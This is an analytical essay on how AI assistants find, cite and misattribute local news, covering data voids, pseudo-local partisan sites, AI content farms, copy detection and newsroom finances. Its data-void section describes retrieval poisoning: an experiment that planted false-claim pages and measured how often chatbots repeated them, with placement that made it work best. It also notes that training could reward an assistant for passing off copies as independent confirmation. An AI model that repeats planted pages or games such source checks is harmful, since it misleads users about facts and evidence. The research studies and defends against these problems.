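Strauss and colleagues also found that the design of the search tool affects how many citations a model gives for the pages it visits. When two models answered the same question, each additional page visited added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations, depending on the model. They attribute the differences to choices such as how much web text a model receives and whether it gets the user's location. The measure counts all links, local or not, so it can't show whether sending a location helps local papers.

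A developer could also favour local outlets directly. None of these studies tested that, though Kerche and colleagues point out that platforms have changed their rankings for other purposes. In November 2024, shortly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature, a journalist at the Poynter Institute asked it for news from three Florida cities. The results included the *New York Post*, *The Sun* and *People* but none of the state's largest newspapers (Poynter, 2024). OpenAI had said its publishing partners would not automatically get priority, but the owners of all three publications had signed deals with it.

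An assistant that favours local outlets may also favour sites that imitate them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) summarises NPR's finding that ChatGPT cited a network of such sites in about half of its test answers on competitive House races. Favouring sites with a town's name in the masthead would help these imitators most. Limiting searches to well-known sites would exclude them, but it would also exclude local weeklies. A human-checked list, such as Medill's database of outlets that publish original local stories, would avoid both problems, but somebody would have to keep it up to date.

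An assistant can also read public records directly. Council Platform's *Chat to website AI assistant* describes a planned tool from a company that builds council websites. The tool would answer only from a site's own pages and documents, including PDFs, and would have to give references. In a county without a newspaper, council minutes may be the best remaining record, and few residents will read through them. The evidence that people benefit from such tools is thin. Nearly 70 percent of users of an early GOV.UK Chat prototype in 2023 found it useful, but the same testing exposed problems with accuracy and safety. Minutes also appear weeks after the meeting, and until then only news reports can provide the result of a vote.

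AI assistants could easily show a date beside each claim, so a resident could see that a clinic's opening hours came from a page last updated in April. OpenAI tells users to check when a page was published or last changed, which leaves that work to them. Confusion about time caused only 1.8 percent of the errors in the BBC test, but Suzgun and colleagues think the true share is higher because some of these mistakes were counted under pages with different details.

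Assistants could also say when they have found no local coverage. Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT Misrepresents Publisher Content* describes an early test of ChatGPT's search. Asked for the source of a quotation from *The New York Times*, the chatbot named a site that had copied the article, when it could have declined to answer.

Scoring methods discourage chatbots from admitting that they couldn't find an answer. When Suzgun and colleagues tested the chatbots without answer options, the graders marked "I could not find" as wrong. That is fair when the answer exists and the chatbot missed it, but it also means that a chatbot scores no worse by guessing. Companies can still instruct a model to acknowledge what it may not know. Anthropic's published prompt directs Claude to say when it may not know about recent events, while xAI's told Grok that its knowledge had no strict cutoff.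 Grok scored higher than Claude, but Suzgun and colleagues do not claim that the prompts explain the difference.

A useful message would also say, if possible, why the assistant found no news reports. The county may have no reporters, the search engine may not have indexed the local paper, or the assistant may have been unable to open the story. The software can often narrow this down, because it can detect when a site has refused its crawler. The assistant could then tell the resident that the weekly has a story about the clinic, which she will have to read on its website. If the search finds no outlet, the assistant can't tell whether one exists, but it can say that its answer relies only on the county's own pages.

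### What researchers can ask of ChatGPT in Europe

Most of the evidence comes from people who sent questions to an assistant and examined its answers. They could rarely tell which step in the selection of sources had removed a local paper. A European law may soon let some researchers examine how the assistants work internally.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. The threshold for designation is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had declared more than three times as many. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under these rules, according to *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, by the law firm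 Pinsent Masons. OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply.

Article 34 of the Act requires OpenAI to assess the systemic risks of its service. Kerche and colleagues read this as including risks from how ChatGPT retrieves and selects sources. Article 40 gives researchers vetted by the authorities a right to request data for studying such risks, including risks to media pluralism. These researchers could ask how often ChatGPT searches when people ask about their town, what search terms it writes, which pages the search returns, and which of those it opens and cites. Kerche and colleagues had no list of the pages that GPT-4o mini retrieved, and Strauss and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's logs were incomplete. OpenAI's internal data could supply such a list and show whether the logs were incomplete.

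How much information OpenAI will have to hand over is uncertain. The Digital Services Act lets a company ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets, and ChatGPT's method of ranking sources is probably a trade secret. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many open questions to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

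The right of access also covers only research on risks within the EU, so nobody could use it to request the logs for an American county. A researcher could instead study a region of Spain or Poland where some towns have a newspaper and others have none. If ChatGPT finds the local papers there but leaves them out of its answers, the problem is how it selects pages. If they never appear in the search results, the problem is the index or the ranking. American papers could learn from either result if ChatGPT searches in much the same way in the US and the EU.

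## What fills the gap where no newsroom reports

An assistant that searches for local news and finds none will usually answer anyway, using whatever pages the search returned. In a county without a newspaper, those pages may come from the county government or from someone who noticed that no one else was writing about the place.

### Data voids

Researchers call such a gap a data void. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in May 2018 for search queries that return few or no results, according to *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2019), a report he wrote with the technology researcher danah boyd. Their earlier paper of the same name (2018) contrasts "basketball", which many people search for, with "underwater basket weaving", which few do. Someone who publishes a page about underwater basket weaving may supply most of what a searcher reads, because the page doesn't compete with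 thousands of others as a basketball page would.

A void can open suddenly, as one did after the mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017. People published false claims blaming left-wing groups before any official information was available, and searches for the town's name turned up those claims. An event like that draws reporters from all over the country, who soon fill the void. Reporters don't travel to cover a county board, so if the weekly has closed, the void around the board's clinic vote stays open.

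Golebiewski and boyd wrote about search engines, which at least show the user a page of odd-looking results. A chatbot turns the same results into a few fluent paragraphs. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33 percent of answers. NewsGuard said the network floods the web with falsehoods so that AI models will pick them up, a tactic it called grooming.

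Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested that explanation against a simpler one. They repeatedly put 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland, collecting 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported the false claim, and 8 percent linked to the network. Almost all the links appeared in answers about details too obscure for mainstream outlets to have covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots had used poor sources because they lacked good ones.

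The sample is small, and the researchers wrote several questions to match stories only the network had published. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, puts more weight on deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. The two explanations are compatible, because an operator with a motive can publish a bad page and a void can lead a search to return it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create voids on purpose.

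In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured how often a single web page influenced chatbots' answers. They invented 56 harmless false claims, such as one that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red, and published one page for each. About a month later they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. Of the 504 answers, 31 percent repeated material from the planted page or linked to it.

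The result depended mostly on where the page was. Pages on a well-established site turned up in 56 percent of answers, compared with 29 percent for pages on new sites that Google had indexed and zero for pages on new sites that the researchers left for search engines to find.

Only 27 percent of the answers that used a planted page attached any warning to it, so most users would have had no reason to doubt it. The share was 41 percent for sceptical questions and 16 percent for neutral ones, but asking sceptically did not reliably keep the page out of the answer.

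These figures describe users who already had the false idea, because every question contained the planted claim or its vocabulary. Newer models have also since replaced the ones tested. A resident who asks what is happening at the clinic would not trigger a planted claim in this way, but she could still get an answer from a site built to look like her local paper.

### Ten sites for ten candidates

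NPR, the American public radio broadcaster, found such sites shortly before the midterm elections of November 2026. Its journalists drafted 37 questions about the elections, many on competitive races for the House of Representatives, and ran each one once on ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search on October 22 and 23. According to Bot Mutiny's account, 19 of ChatGPT's answers cited at least one article from a single network of websites. Seventeen of those cited a site posing as a local news outlet, and two cited the network's state-level sites.

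When asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District care about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, credited him with the most detailed published plan, and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The *Beacon* presents itself as covering Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 stories it had published were about McCann.

The *Beacon* is one of ten "local news" sites that each promote one Democrat in a close House race. Each candidate also has a second site that carries only opinion articles in their favour. VisionHeight, a digital security firm, traced the ten to a larger group of 37 sites that promote candidates for federal, state and local office. Most of the candidates are Democrats, but some are running for nonpartisan posts such as judgeships. The operator set up all 37 sites on September 15 and registered all but one within eight minutes.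 VisionHeight thinks the operator may have used AI to write some articles, because they appeared in batches.

NPR could not identify that operator. JoAnna Mendoza, an Arizona candidate whom the sites promoted, denied being behind them, as did the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee. McCann and three Democratic fundraising groups did not reply.

The sites suit chatbots unusually well because they explicitly allow many AI crawlers, which unreliable sites in general are less likely to block, and because many of their articles are written as questions and answers. In the Michigan case, the number of articles may have mattered more than the format. ChatGPT ranked the candidates by how much detail they had published, and somebody had published 16 articles about one of them. His plan may well have been the most detailed, but a candidate with an equally good plan and no such articles would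 probably have ranked lower, and the reader could not have known why.

Kalamazoo has professional newsrooms, and this void was limited to one issue in one race. Many towns with a good paper must have gaps that size. The gaps are wider for lower offices. ChatGPT cited a site called the *Wolverine State Report* every time for five Michigan city council candidates whom the site covered.

Other assistants did better. Gemini cited none of the sites and declined to answer seven questions, and Google's AI Overviews did not mention the sites. VisionHeight had seen at least one of them on Google's first page of results in early October, above the election reference site Ballotpedia. Google said it had found a policy violation and taken swift action, so some of the difference may come from that action rather than from better source selection.

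OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can judge for themselves, and that the company acts on problems that others report. NPR then ran one of its questions five more times. ChatGPT cited the *Beacon* in all five answers, although it no longer always said McCann had the best plan.

NPR's test does not show that the answers were false or that they changed a vote. Most of the sites are openly partisan in tone, and they link to real sources such as congressional voting records. They are deceptive because their mastheads present them as news outlets.

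### Republican and older networks

Republicans have similar networks. One Nation, a non-profit that works with the Senate Republicans' main fundraising group, runs at least six sites that look like state news outlets, according to Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* (summer 2026). The sites cover Alaska, Georgia, Iowa, Maine, New Hampshire and Ohio, which all have important Senate races. The *Alaska Navigator* calls itself independent news, but its articles praise Senator Dan Sullivan. One credits him with leading the fight against fentanyl, based on a single vote that 83 other senators also cast.

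One Nation registered the *Navigator*'s web address in March 2026, but the site has an article dated January. The site in Georgia copied the full text of a story by 11Alive, an Atlanta broadcaster, and presented it as its own.

Unlike the network behind the *Beacon*, these sites name their owner, though only in faint type at the bottom of the page. One Nation does not have to name its donors. It also found readers in a more expensive way, spending about $199,000 to $275,000 on Facebook and Instagram ads. Popular Information did not test whether chatbots cite the sites.

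The practice is much older than chatbots. Metric Media, the best-known network, had nearly 1,300 sites, and researchers at the Tow Center, writing in Columbia Journalism Review, traced payments to it from organisations tied to conservative megadonors. Such sites mix partisan articles with neutral items. *Micro-Targeted Pseudo-Local News*, an analysis of the network, gives the example of repeated updates on voter registration deadlines. An assistant could cite one of those updates in answer to an innocent question, and the link would lend credibility to the rest of the site.

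On the Democratic side, Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) described sites in ten swing states that placed attacks on Republicans among stories about local sports and attractions. Their "About Us" pages named a company called Local Report Inc. and their mastheads pointed to the *American Independent*, a progressive outlet. The *California Courier*, by contrast, discloses neither its owner nor its funding and appears to have ties to conservative groups, according to The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026).

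By June 2024 NewsGuard had counted 1,265 sites that posed as neutral local news while serving a party or a foreign government. The Washington Times (2024) compared that with the country's 1,213 daily newspapers. The comparison overstates the sites' importance, because it leaves out weeklies, which are much more numerous than dailies, and because many of the sites publish little that anyone reads. But low readership is less reassuring when software also reads the sites, because an AI assistant can cite an article that no person has opened.

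### Machine-written local news

Some imitation newsrooms don't promote a political candidate. WLRN (2026), a Miami public radio station, reported that AI had generated the *South Florida Standard*'s bilingual editor-in-chief and its staff of local journalists, with their headshots and biographies. The site took articles from real news outlets and put them through AI before republishing them. Its administrators said they had not meant to plagiarise.

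An administrator said the aim was to build up the site's standing with search engines and sell the address to an investor, according to Futurism's *Sloperation Down*. Reporters traced the site to the owner of a Philadelphia image-management firm who ran 17 similar sites around the country. A $10 web address and one text prompt are enough to start such a site, according to PetaPixel's *These Reporters Working at Local Florida News Website Were Actually AI-Generated* (2026).

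Nobody has a good count of machine-written sites that pose as local papers. The nearest figure covers "AI content farms" of all kinds, meaning sites that publish large amounts of AI text without much human oversight. NewsGuard (2026), which sells its list of these sites to advertisers and platforms, had identified more than 3,000 by March 2026. The Decoder reported that the number had doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 a month. Doubling to 3,000 in a year takes an average of about 125 new sites a month, so either growth had sped up or detection had improved.

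Real newspapers also publish AI text. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, to check 186,507 articles from 1,528 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2 percent as AI-generated and about 4 percent as a mixture of human and AI writing.

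The share was 9.3 percent at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 percent at larger ones. More than 15 percent of articles from the Boone and CherryRoad chains carried one of the two labels, compared with under 1 percent from Hearst. By subject, the share was highest for weather and among the lowest for crime and war. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, seven disclosed the use of AI.

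Two of the researchers developed Pangram, so independent checks of it matter. One check found that it wrongly labels 0.08 percent of human-written articles as AI, which would produce about 150 errors in a collection this size, compared with roughly 17,000 flagged articles. GPTZero, a rival detector, agreed with 98 percent of Pangram's "human" labels in a sample but only 78 percent of its "AI" labels. The overall finding is reliable, but the exact share of AI articles is uncertain. The labels also cannot show whether a reporter gathered the facts and then had a chatbot write them up.

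If a reporter for a county weekly goes to the meeting and has a model draft her story, the story is still original reporting, though it may be less accurate. Russell and colleagues found hallucinated (made-up) claims in 41 percent of articles labelled AI-generated. That was 8.2 times the rate for articles labelled human, which implies about 5 percent for those. Some of the gap could come from the kinds of article that papers assign to AI and from lighter editing at the papers that use it most.

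Machine-written text can go back into a language model by the same two routes as any other page. Deduplication of training data is less likely to catch an AI rewrite of the clinic story than a word-for-word reprint. If the rewrite changed "the end of the year" to "the end of the month", the wrong date can stay in the training data.

When an assistant searches for a story, it may use the rewrite in place of an original it cannot open. If it finds both, the rewrite can look like confirmation from a second newsroom. The planted-page experiment suggests that one such page can be enough to affect an assistant's answer when there is little else to find. None of these studies measures how much machine-written local news has already reached training data or answers.

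### Software that reads the public record

AI can also supply reliable text where no newsroom reports, by drawing on public records. Councils, courts and police forces publish far more than a small newsroom can read, and a county with no newsroom has no reporters to read any of it.

Cifliku and Heuer built two prototypes that do this kind of reading and showed videos of them to the 21 German journalists they interviewed. In the videos, the software went through police press releases online, copied the details of each crime into a spreadsheet, wrote a report and mapped where the crimes happened. With the first prototype, a user shows the software once which parts of a page to copy, and it repeats those steps for the rest. It can only do what it has been shown, so it is easier to check than the second, where the user types an instruction and a language model decides what to click. Both let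 the user inspect a log and download the spreadsheet, so a reporter could compare any entry with the original release.

Cifliku and Heuer made the prototypes to start a discussion and did not measure their error rates. The journalists were wary, and two said that AI summaries of articles mostly contained factual mistakes that took time to correct. Others wanted more modest help, such as a tool that looks through material online "to see if there is something to write about". A mistake by such a tool would waste a reporter's phone call but would never reach the public.

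A tool for public meetings would need an extra step. Speech recognition would turn the recording of the October 13 meeting into a transcript, and a language model would summarise it item by item, ideally with links to the matching moments in the recording. Residents could read the summary the next morning instead of waiting weeks for the minutes. Likely mistakes include confusing "fifteen" with "fifty", missing a name the microphone didn't pick up, and omitting a vote taken by show of hands. Two in five of the AI-labelled newspaper articles contained hallucinations, which is a reason to read such summaries before publishing them, though a model that works from a full transcript should be less likely to invent details than one that writes from a short prompt.

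Even a perfect transcript would not include the grant, because the finance director mentioned it in the corridor. Software could still find the state's grant programme online, determine that the clinic would have qualified and check that the county is not among the recipients. But the county would also be missing from that list if it had applied and been rejected. Somebody would have to ask for the application to learn that there wasn't one.

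An AI agent could email that request, but someone would first have to give it the task, and the finance director would have to reply. The director told the reporter without a written request, perhaps because she knew her. Software that only reads published records cannot send a request or find a document that an office has never disclosed.

Unlike software, a resident who volunteers to sit through a meeting can see the raised hands, follow the finance director out and ask why the clinic is short of money. But volunteers may be friends or opponents of the people they write about, they rarely have an editor, and they may stop coming after a few months. Software and volunteers would work better together. The software could read every agenda in five counties and pick out the one that lists a "clinic closure", and a volunteer could go to that meeting.

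The notes then have to be posted where a search engine will find them. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, pages on new, unindexed sites never appeared in an answer, while a single page on an established site often did. Those pages were false, but a true one should have at least as good a chance. ChatGPT may therefore not find a volunteer's new blog about the county board for months, and the volunteer would do better to ask the public library to post the notes on its website.

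## Tracing an answer back to the original report

When an assistant tells a resident that the county clinic is closing, it usually attaches links, and many readers will take a link as proof. But the assistant may have found a page that doesn't support the sentence beside it, or one that supports the sentence but isn't where the fact was first reported. A link to the automatic summary site, for example, leads to a real page that gives the vote, but the site got the vote from the television station, which had rewritten the weekly's story.

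The presence of links is a poor guide to an answer's quality. In the test on same-day BBC stories, Suzgun and colleagues found at least one link in 97.8 percent of GPT-5's answers and 84.7 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's, yet Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly. Across the six chatbots, they found no significant relation between linking and accuracy.

### Does the page support the sentence?

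About one claim in nine in Google's AI Overviews has no clear support in the pages the overviews cite. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. A language model split these into 98,020 individual claims and compared each one with the text of the cited pages. The pages did not mention 7.0 percent of the claims, contradicted 2.7 percent and conflicted with one another on 1.4 percent.

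An overview contained about 13 claims on average, so this means more than one unsupported claim per overview. The true rate may be somewhat lower because Xu and colleagues could not check social media and video pages, which Google cites often. A claim that came from a YouTube video could therefore count as unsupported. They also counted a claim as supported if any cited page supported it, so a reader who clicks the nearest link may not find it there.

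Failure rates look higher when people grade whole answers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025 they put 30 shared questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot in 14 languages. Some broadcasters added questions on national and local issues, which brought the total to 3,113 graded answers, but the main results cover only the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

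The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of answers. Serious sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31 percent of answers, and 20 percent had major problems with accuracy. Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall sourcing figure would be about 18 percent.

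A sourcing problem could mean that an answer gave no links, that the linked page didn't contain the claim, or that the assistant credited a broadcaster without linking to it. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described many links as "ceremonial citations", which look like research but don't support the text. In an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used three. One of the unused pages was a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak.

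The broadcasters have a stake in these results because they want AI companies to give them more control over their content and credit them more clearly. They also asked the assistants to use their own reporting where possible, which few ordinary users would do. Still, the BBC's share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in its first round to 37 percent in this one, so the method can show improvement. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still using the 2025 figures to call for rules on AI-generated news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

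### Is it the original page?

In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported on a Tow Center test of whether eight AI search tools could identify the article an excerpt came from. The researchers gave each tool an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries. Perplexity got 37 percent wrong and Grok 3 got 94 percent wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but signalled doubt only 15 times.

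For Grok 3, 154 of the 200 citations led to error pages, so it was unclear whether the cited pages existed. The task was easy for an ordinary search engine, because the researchers chose excerpts for which Google returned the original among its first three results. They ran each query only once, so the error rates are a rough baseline for early 2025.

Some working links led to copies. Perplexity had a partnership with the *Texas Tribune*, but its paid version cited syndicated copies for three of the ten *Tribune* excerpts. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a copy of a *USA Today* article on Yahoo News. In both cases the wording was right, but the credit went to the republisher.

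Syndication hides a story's origin even from careful readers. The Associated Press and other American wire services distributed their member newspapers' stories as well as their own, according to *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022). Wire staff edited the stories, regional bureaus could edit them again, and local papers cut them to fit. A story could therefore begin at one small paper and reach another under the wire service's name. AI assistants can obscure the origin further. The Belgian broadcaster RTBF found that Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" about articles that came almost entirely from news agencies, although the articles credited the agencies.

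Sometimes a reader has to go through several sources to trace a claim. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed one claim to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. The page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*.

### Counting independent origins

Suppose a resident asks in December why the clinic is closing, and the answer cites five pages: the weekly's story, the regional daily's reprint, the television station's rewrite, the summary site and the county's minutes, which are online by then. The first four are the weekly's story or derive from it. The minutes come from the clerk, who was also at the meeting. The five citations therefore provide only two independent accounts of the vote.

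The number can differ for each sentence in the answer:

| Statement | Cited pages that contain it | Independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| The board voted five to two to close the clinic | All five | Two: the reporter and the clerk |
| The county never applied for the grant | The weekly and the daily | One: the finance director's remark to the reporter |
| The building is already for sale | The television station and the summary site | One: the chair's remark to the station |

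Independent origins matter because they are less likely to be wrong together. Suppose the reporter and the clerk each write down the wrong closing date at one meeting in fifty. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong at only one meeting in 2,500. But four copies of the reporter's story will all be wrong whenever the reporter is, at one meeting in fifty.

This kind of false confirmation is common in real answers. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. All had passed Tencent's automatic correctness check, but 33.2 percent cited several web addresses that went back to the same origin.

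The test checks in turn whether the main claim cites a relevant page, whether at least two cited pages support it, and whether those pages have at least two independent origins. Later steps examine how the answer handles conflicting evidence. The score, from 1 to 7, depends on the first step an answer fails. Of the 256 answers, 27 failed one of the first two steps. Another 85 passed those but failed the third, so a check of only whether citations supported the claim would have missed them.

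Developers can use such scores to train an assistant. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model this way, keeping the retrieved pages fixed, and the average rating that another model gave its answers rose from 2.83 to 4.19. But if every page about a fact has the same origin, as with the clinic grant, no truthful answer can score above 3. Training could then reward an assistant for presenting copies as independent confirmation, so the researchers separately checked for answers that scored higher than their sources allowed.

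### Detecting copies

Software can detect reprints by comparing short runs of words. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, broke the opening 2,000 characters of each article into every possible run of five consecutive words and measured the overlap between articles:

J = runs found in both articles / runs found in either article

If the weekly's story has 304 words, it contains 300 five-word runs. A reprint that cuts the last 60 words keeps 240 of them, so J = 240 / 300 = 0.8. If the television station's 84-word rewrite shares four of its 80 runs with the original, J = 4 / 376, or about 0.01. Metales and colleagues counted two articles as copies at an estimated J of 0.6 or more. They used a compact fingerprint of each article to avoid comparing all 20 billion possible pairs.

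Among 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019, the method linked 18.9 percent to a near-copy at another outlet. This probably understates the amount of copying, because the sample held only 28 percent of the collection and the matching articles for many copies were missing. But 27 of the 150 matches the researchers labelled were false, caused by standard text such as login notices. Most of the genuine matches came from news agency stories, syndication or sharing between papers with the same owner.

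To test how many copies the method catches, the researchers edited 200 articles as a newspaper might edit an agency story, removing the agency's credit, the first line and the last 30 percent. The software still recognised 92 percent of them. When three AI models rewrote the same articles, it recognised none.

Publication times can then suggest which version came first. *Rewrite the News* (2026) matches similar sentences across news agencies and traces each back to the earliest available article. But a weekly may put a story online only after a daily has reprinted it, and a site can give a story a false date, as the partisan *Alaska Navigator* seems to have done. The earliest article in a database may also be a copy if the original's publisher blocks the database's crawler.

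Metales and colleagues also tried comparing names. A rewrite usually mentions the same people, places and organisations as the original, while a reporter who has done separate interviews tends to add new ones. This test separated AI rewrites from independent reports of the same event almost perfectly, but it identified only 17 percent of the articles that real outlets had derived from a shared source. It could also miss original reporting, because the station's interview with the board's chair might add no new name if the weekly had already named her.

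### How models respond to repetition

Undetected copies can mislead models as well as readers. Metales and colleagues gave models 80 false claims about invented people, along with supporting reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. Because the people were invented, the models had little other evidence. The table shows the share of false claims that each model accepted.

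| Evidence | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 64% |
| Three identical reports | 71% | 90% | 76% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% |
| Three differently worded reports, with a note that they are rewrites | 57% | 99% | 36% |

The two smaller models accepted claims more often when they were repeated, and notes about which reports shared a source did not help. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64 to 76 percent with identical copies, which was not statistically significant, but it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. That is worrying for local news because text matching also misses rewritten copies. These are older models, and the notes were accurate because the researchers wrote them. An assistant would first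 have to work out for itself which reports shared a source.

In a further test with real news articles, the researchers showed the models only one report from each group of detected copies. The share of copied lies that phi4 accepted fell from around 60 percent to 9 percent, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. The researchers have no solution for separate outlets that agree to publish the same lie in their own words.

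### Attaching a record of origin

Publishers could record where a story came from, so that software wouldn't have to infer it. One way to do this is with content credentials, which are signed records of who made a file and what happened to it afterwards. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC.

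When a publisher issues a file, the publisher's software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. The software stores the hash with details such as the publisher's name and the time, and signs this record with a secret key. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check the signature. The record can also list the earlier works used to make the file, so the regional daily could name the weekly's story.

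Signed provenance records work best for photographs and video, which carry the record inside the file. A web page can carry one too, and the C2PA standard lets publishers hide a record in plain text as invisible characters. But software that cleans web pages for an AI system may strip these characters out. If somebody copies only two paragraphs, their hash won't match the one in the record. A paraphrase is a new text with nothing to connect it to the signed original.

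A valid signature shows who issued a text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the text is true or that its publisher did the reporting. The summary site could sign its version of the clinic story, and the operator of the partisan *Kalamazoo Beacon* could have signed its articles.

Publishers can also describe an article in metadata, fields in the page's code that readers don't normally see. These can give the author and time of publication, the preferred address for a story that appears on several sites, and the work on which an article is based. The television station could use this last field to name the weekly's story, no matter how it had changed the wording. But the field's accuracy depends on the rewriter's honesty, and a site that relies on other outlets' stories has little reason to fill it in.

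The assistant also has to receive information about the original source. In the framework that Zhao and colleagues use, each retrieved page comes with its title, site, address, authority level, publication time and text, but no field for an earlier source. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system that records the chain of sources behind each claim and does not count two chains as independent if they share a source. In one test, the system counted Simple English Wikipedia articles as independent confirmation in all 603 cases, though editors often write these articles by simplifying the ordinary English ones. The paper acknowledges that this did not properly test independence.

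A developer can store an identifier for every training document, such as its web address and collection date. But if deduplication deletes a weekly's original story and keeps a daily's reprint, the surviving identifier points to the wrong paper. *Southern Newswires* (2025), a collection of mid-century newspaper articles, avoids this by keeping all the local versions of a wire story and giving them a shared identifier. AI developers could similarly keep the addresses of all versions while training on only one.

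Even if a developer keeps an identifier for each training document, the model's weights do not link that identifier to the facts in the document. A developer can instead search the training data for passages that match an answer. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace does this for models whose training data the institute has published. It looks for word-for-word matches, so it can miss the source of a paraphrased answer, and a match does not prove that the model learned the fact from that document. Developers can also put identifiers into the training text and teach the model to output them with its answers, but the model can make up an identifier, just as it can make up a scholarly reference.

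### Accuracy, payment and missing reports

A reliable record of origin would help most when a story changes. If the weekly corrects the closing date, an assistant with a record that the other pages derive from the weekly's story can use the correction. Without that record, it has one page with the new date and three with the old one, and may give the old date because more pages support it. The assistant could also tell the resident that the claim about the grant rests on one reporter's account, so she can decide how far to trust it.

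The same record could help direct money to the outlet that did the work. An AI company that pays publishers according to use has to decide whose article it used. If it counted links, the three *Texas Tribune* excerpts that Perplexity traced to syndicated copies would count towards the sites that republished them. A record of origin would identify the *Tribune*, but a contract would still have to specify whether the *Tribune*, the republisher or both get paid. For rewrites, someone would also have to decide how much of the station's story was the weekly's work.

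If the weekly had closed before the vote, a record of origin would lead only to the county's minutes, which leave out the grant. An assistant may also misread the lack of a report. When asked about Musk's gesture, Perplexity found nothing on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not given a Nazi salute. An assistant that reasoned the same way about the clinic would find no story about a grant and conclude that there was no grant to apply for.

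## How AI answers affect the income of newsrooms

A resident who learns from a chatbot that a local clinic is closing may never open the weekly newspaper's story about it, and the paper then earns nothing from the advertisements beside that story. Losing enough visits this way could close the paper. The chatbot would then have no report of the next local vote to draw on, so AI answers may be shrinking the supply of reporting they depend on. But newspapers were closing for other reasons long before chatbots existed, and most of the closures happened in that earlier period.

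### Closures before chatbots

The United States had nearly 9,000 newspapers in 2004 and has about 5,400 now, according to the Medill Local News Initiative. Even if papers have closed at 2.8 a week since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the pace in Medill's last two counts, only about 550 would have closed in that time, or 15 percent of the total loss.

Newspapers are also still closing for reasons older than AI answers. Print advertising is slumping. Newsprint has become expensive, partly because American mills closed or stopped making it, and by April 2026 only one domestic producer was left. Many small papers closed or merged when their owners retired and could not find a buyer. Dick Tofel, an industry consultant who co-founded the investigative outlet ProPublica, expects the rate of future closures to depend on the economy, with "an enormous number of failures" if there is a recession.

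AI could still contribute to a closure that looks like one of these. Anyone thinking of buying a weekly newspaper will check the trend in its website's income, so falling traffic may be part of the reason a retiring owner can't find a successor.

### How many visits a weekly can lose

A small model shows how the causes combine. The weekly can stay open if

r × N × (1 − s) + L ≥ F

A newspaper spends F a year on reporting, and its website would get N visits a year without AI answers, each earning r. If a share s of those visits is lost to AI answers and the paper earns L a year from licences to AI companies, its income from visits and licences covers the cost of reporting as long as s is no more than 1 − (F − L) / (r × N).

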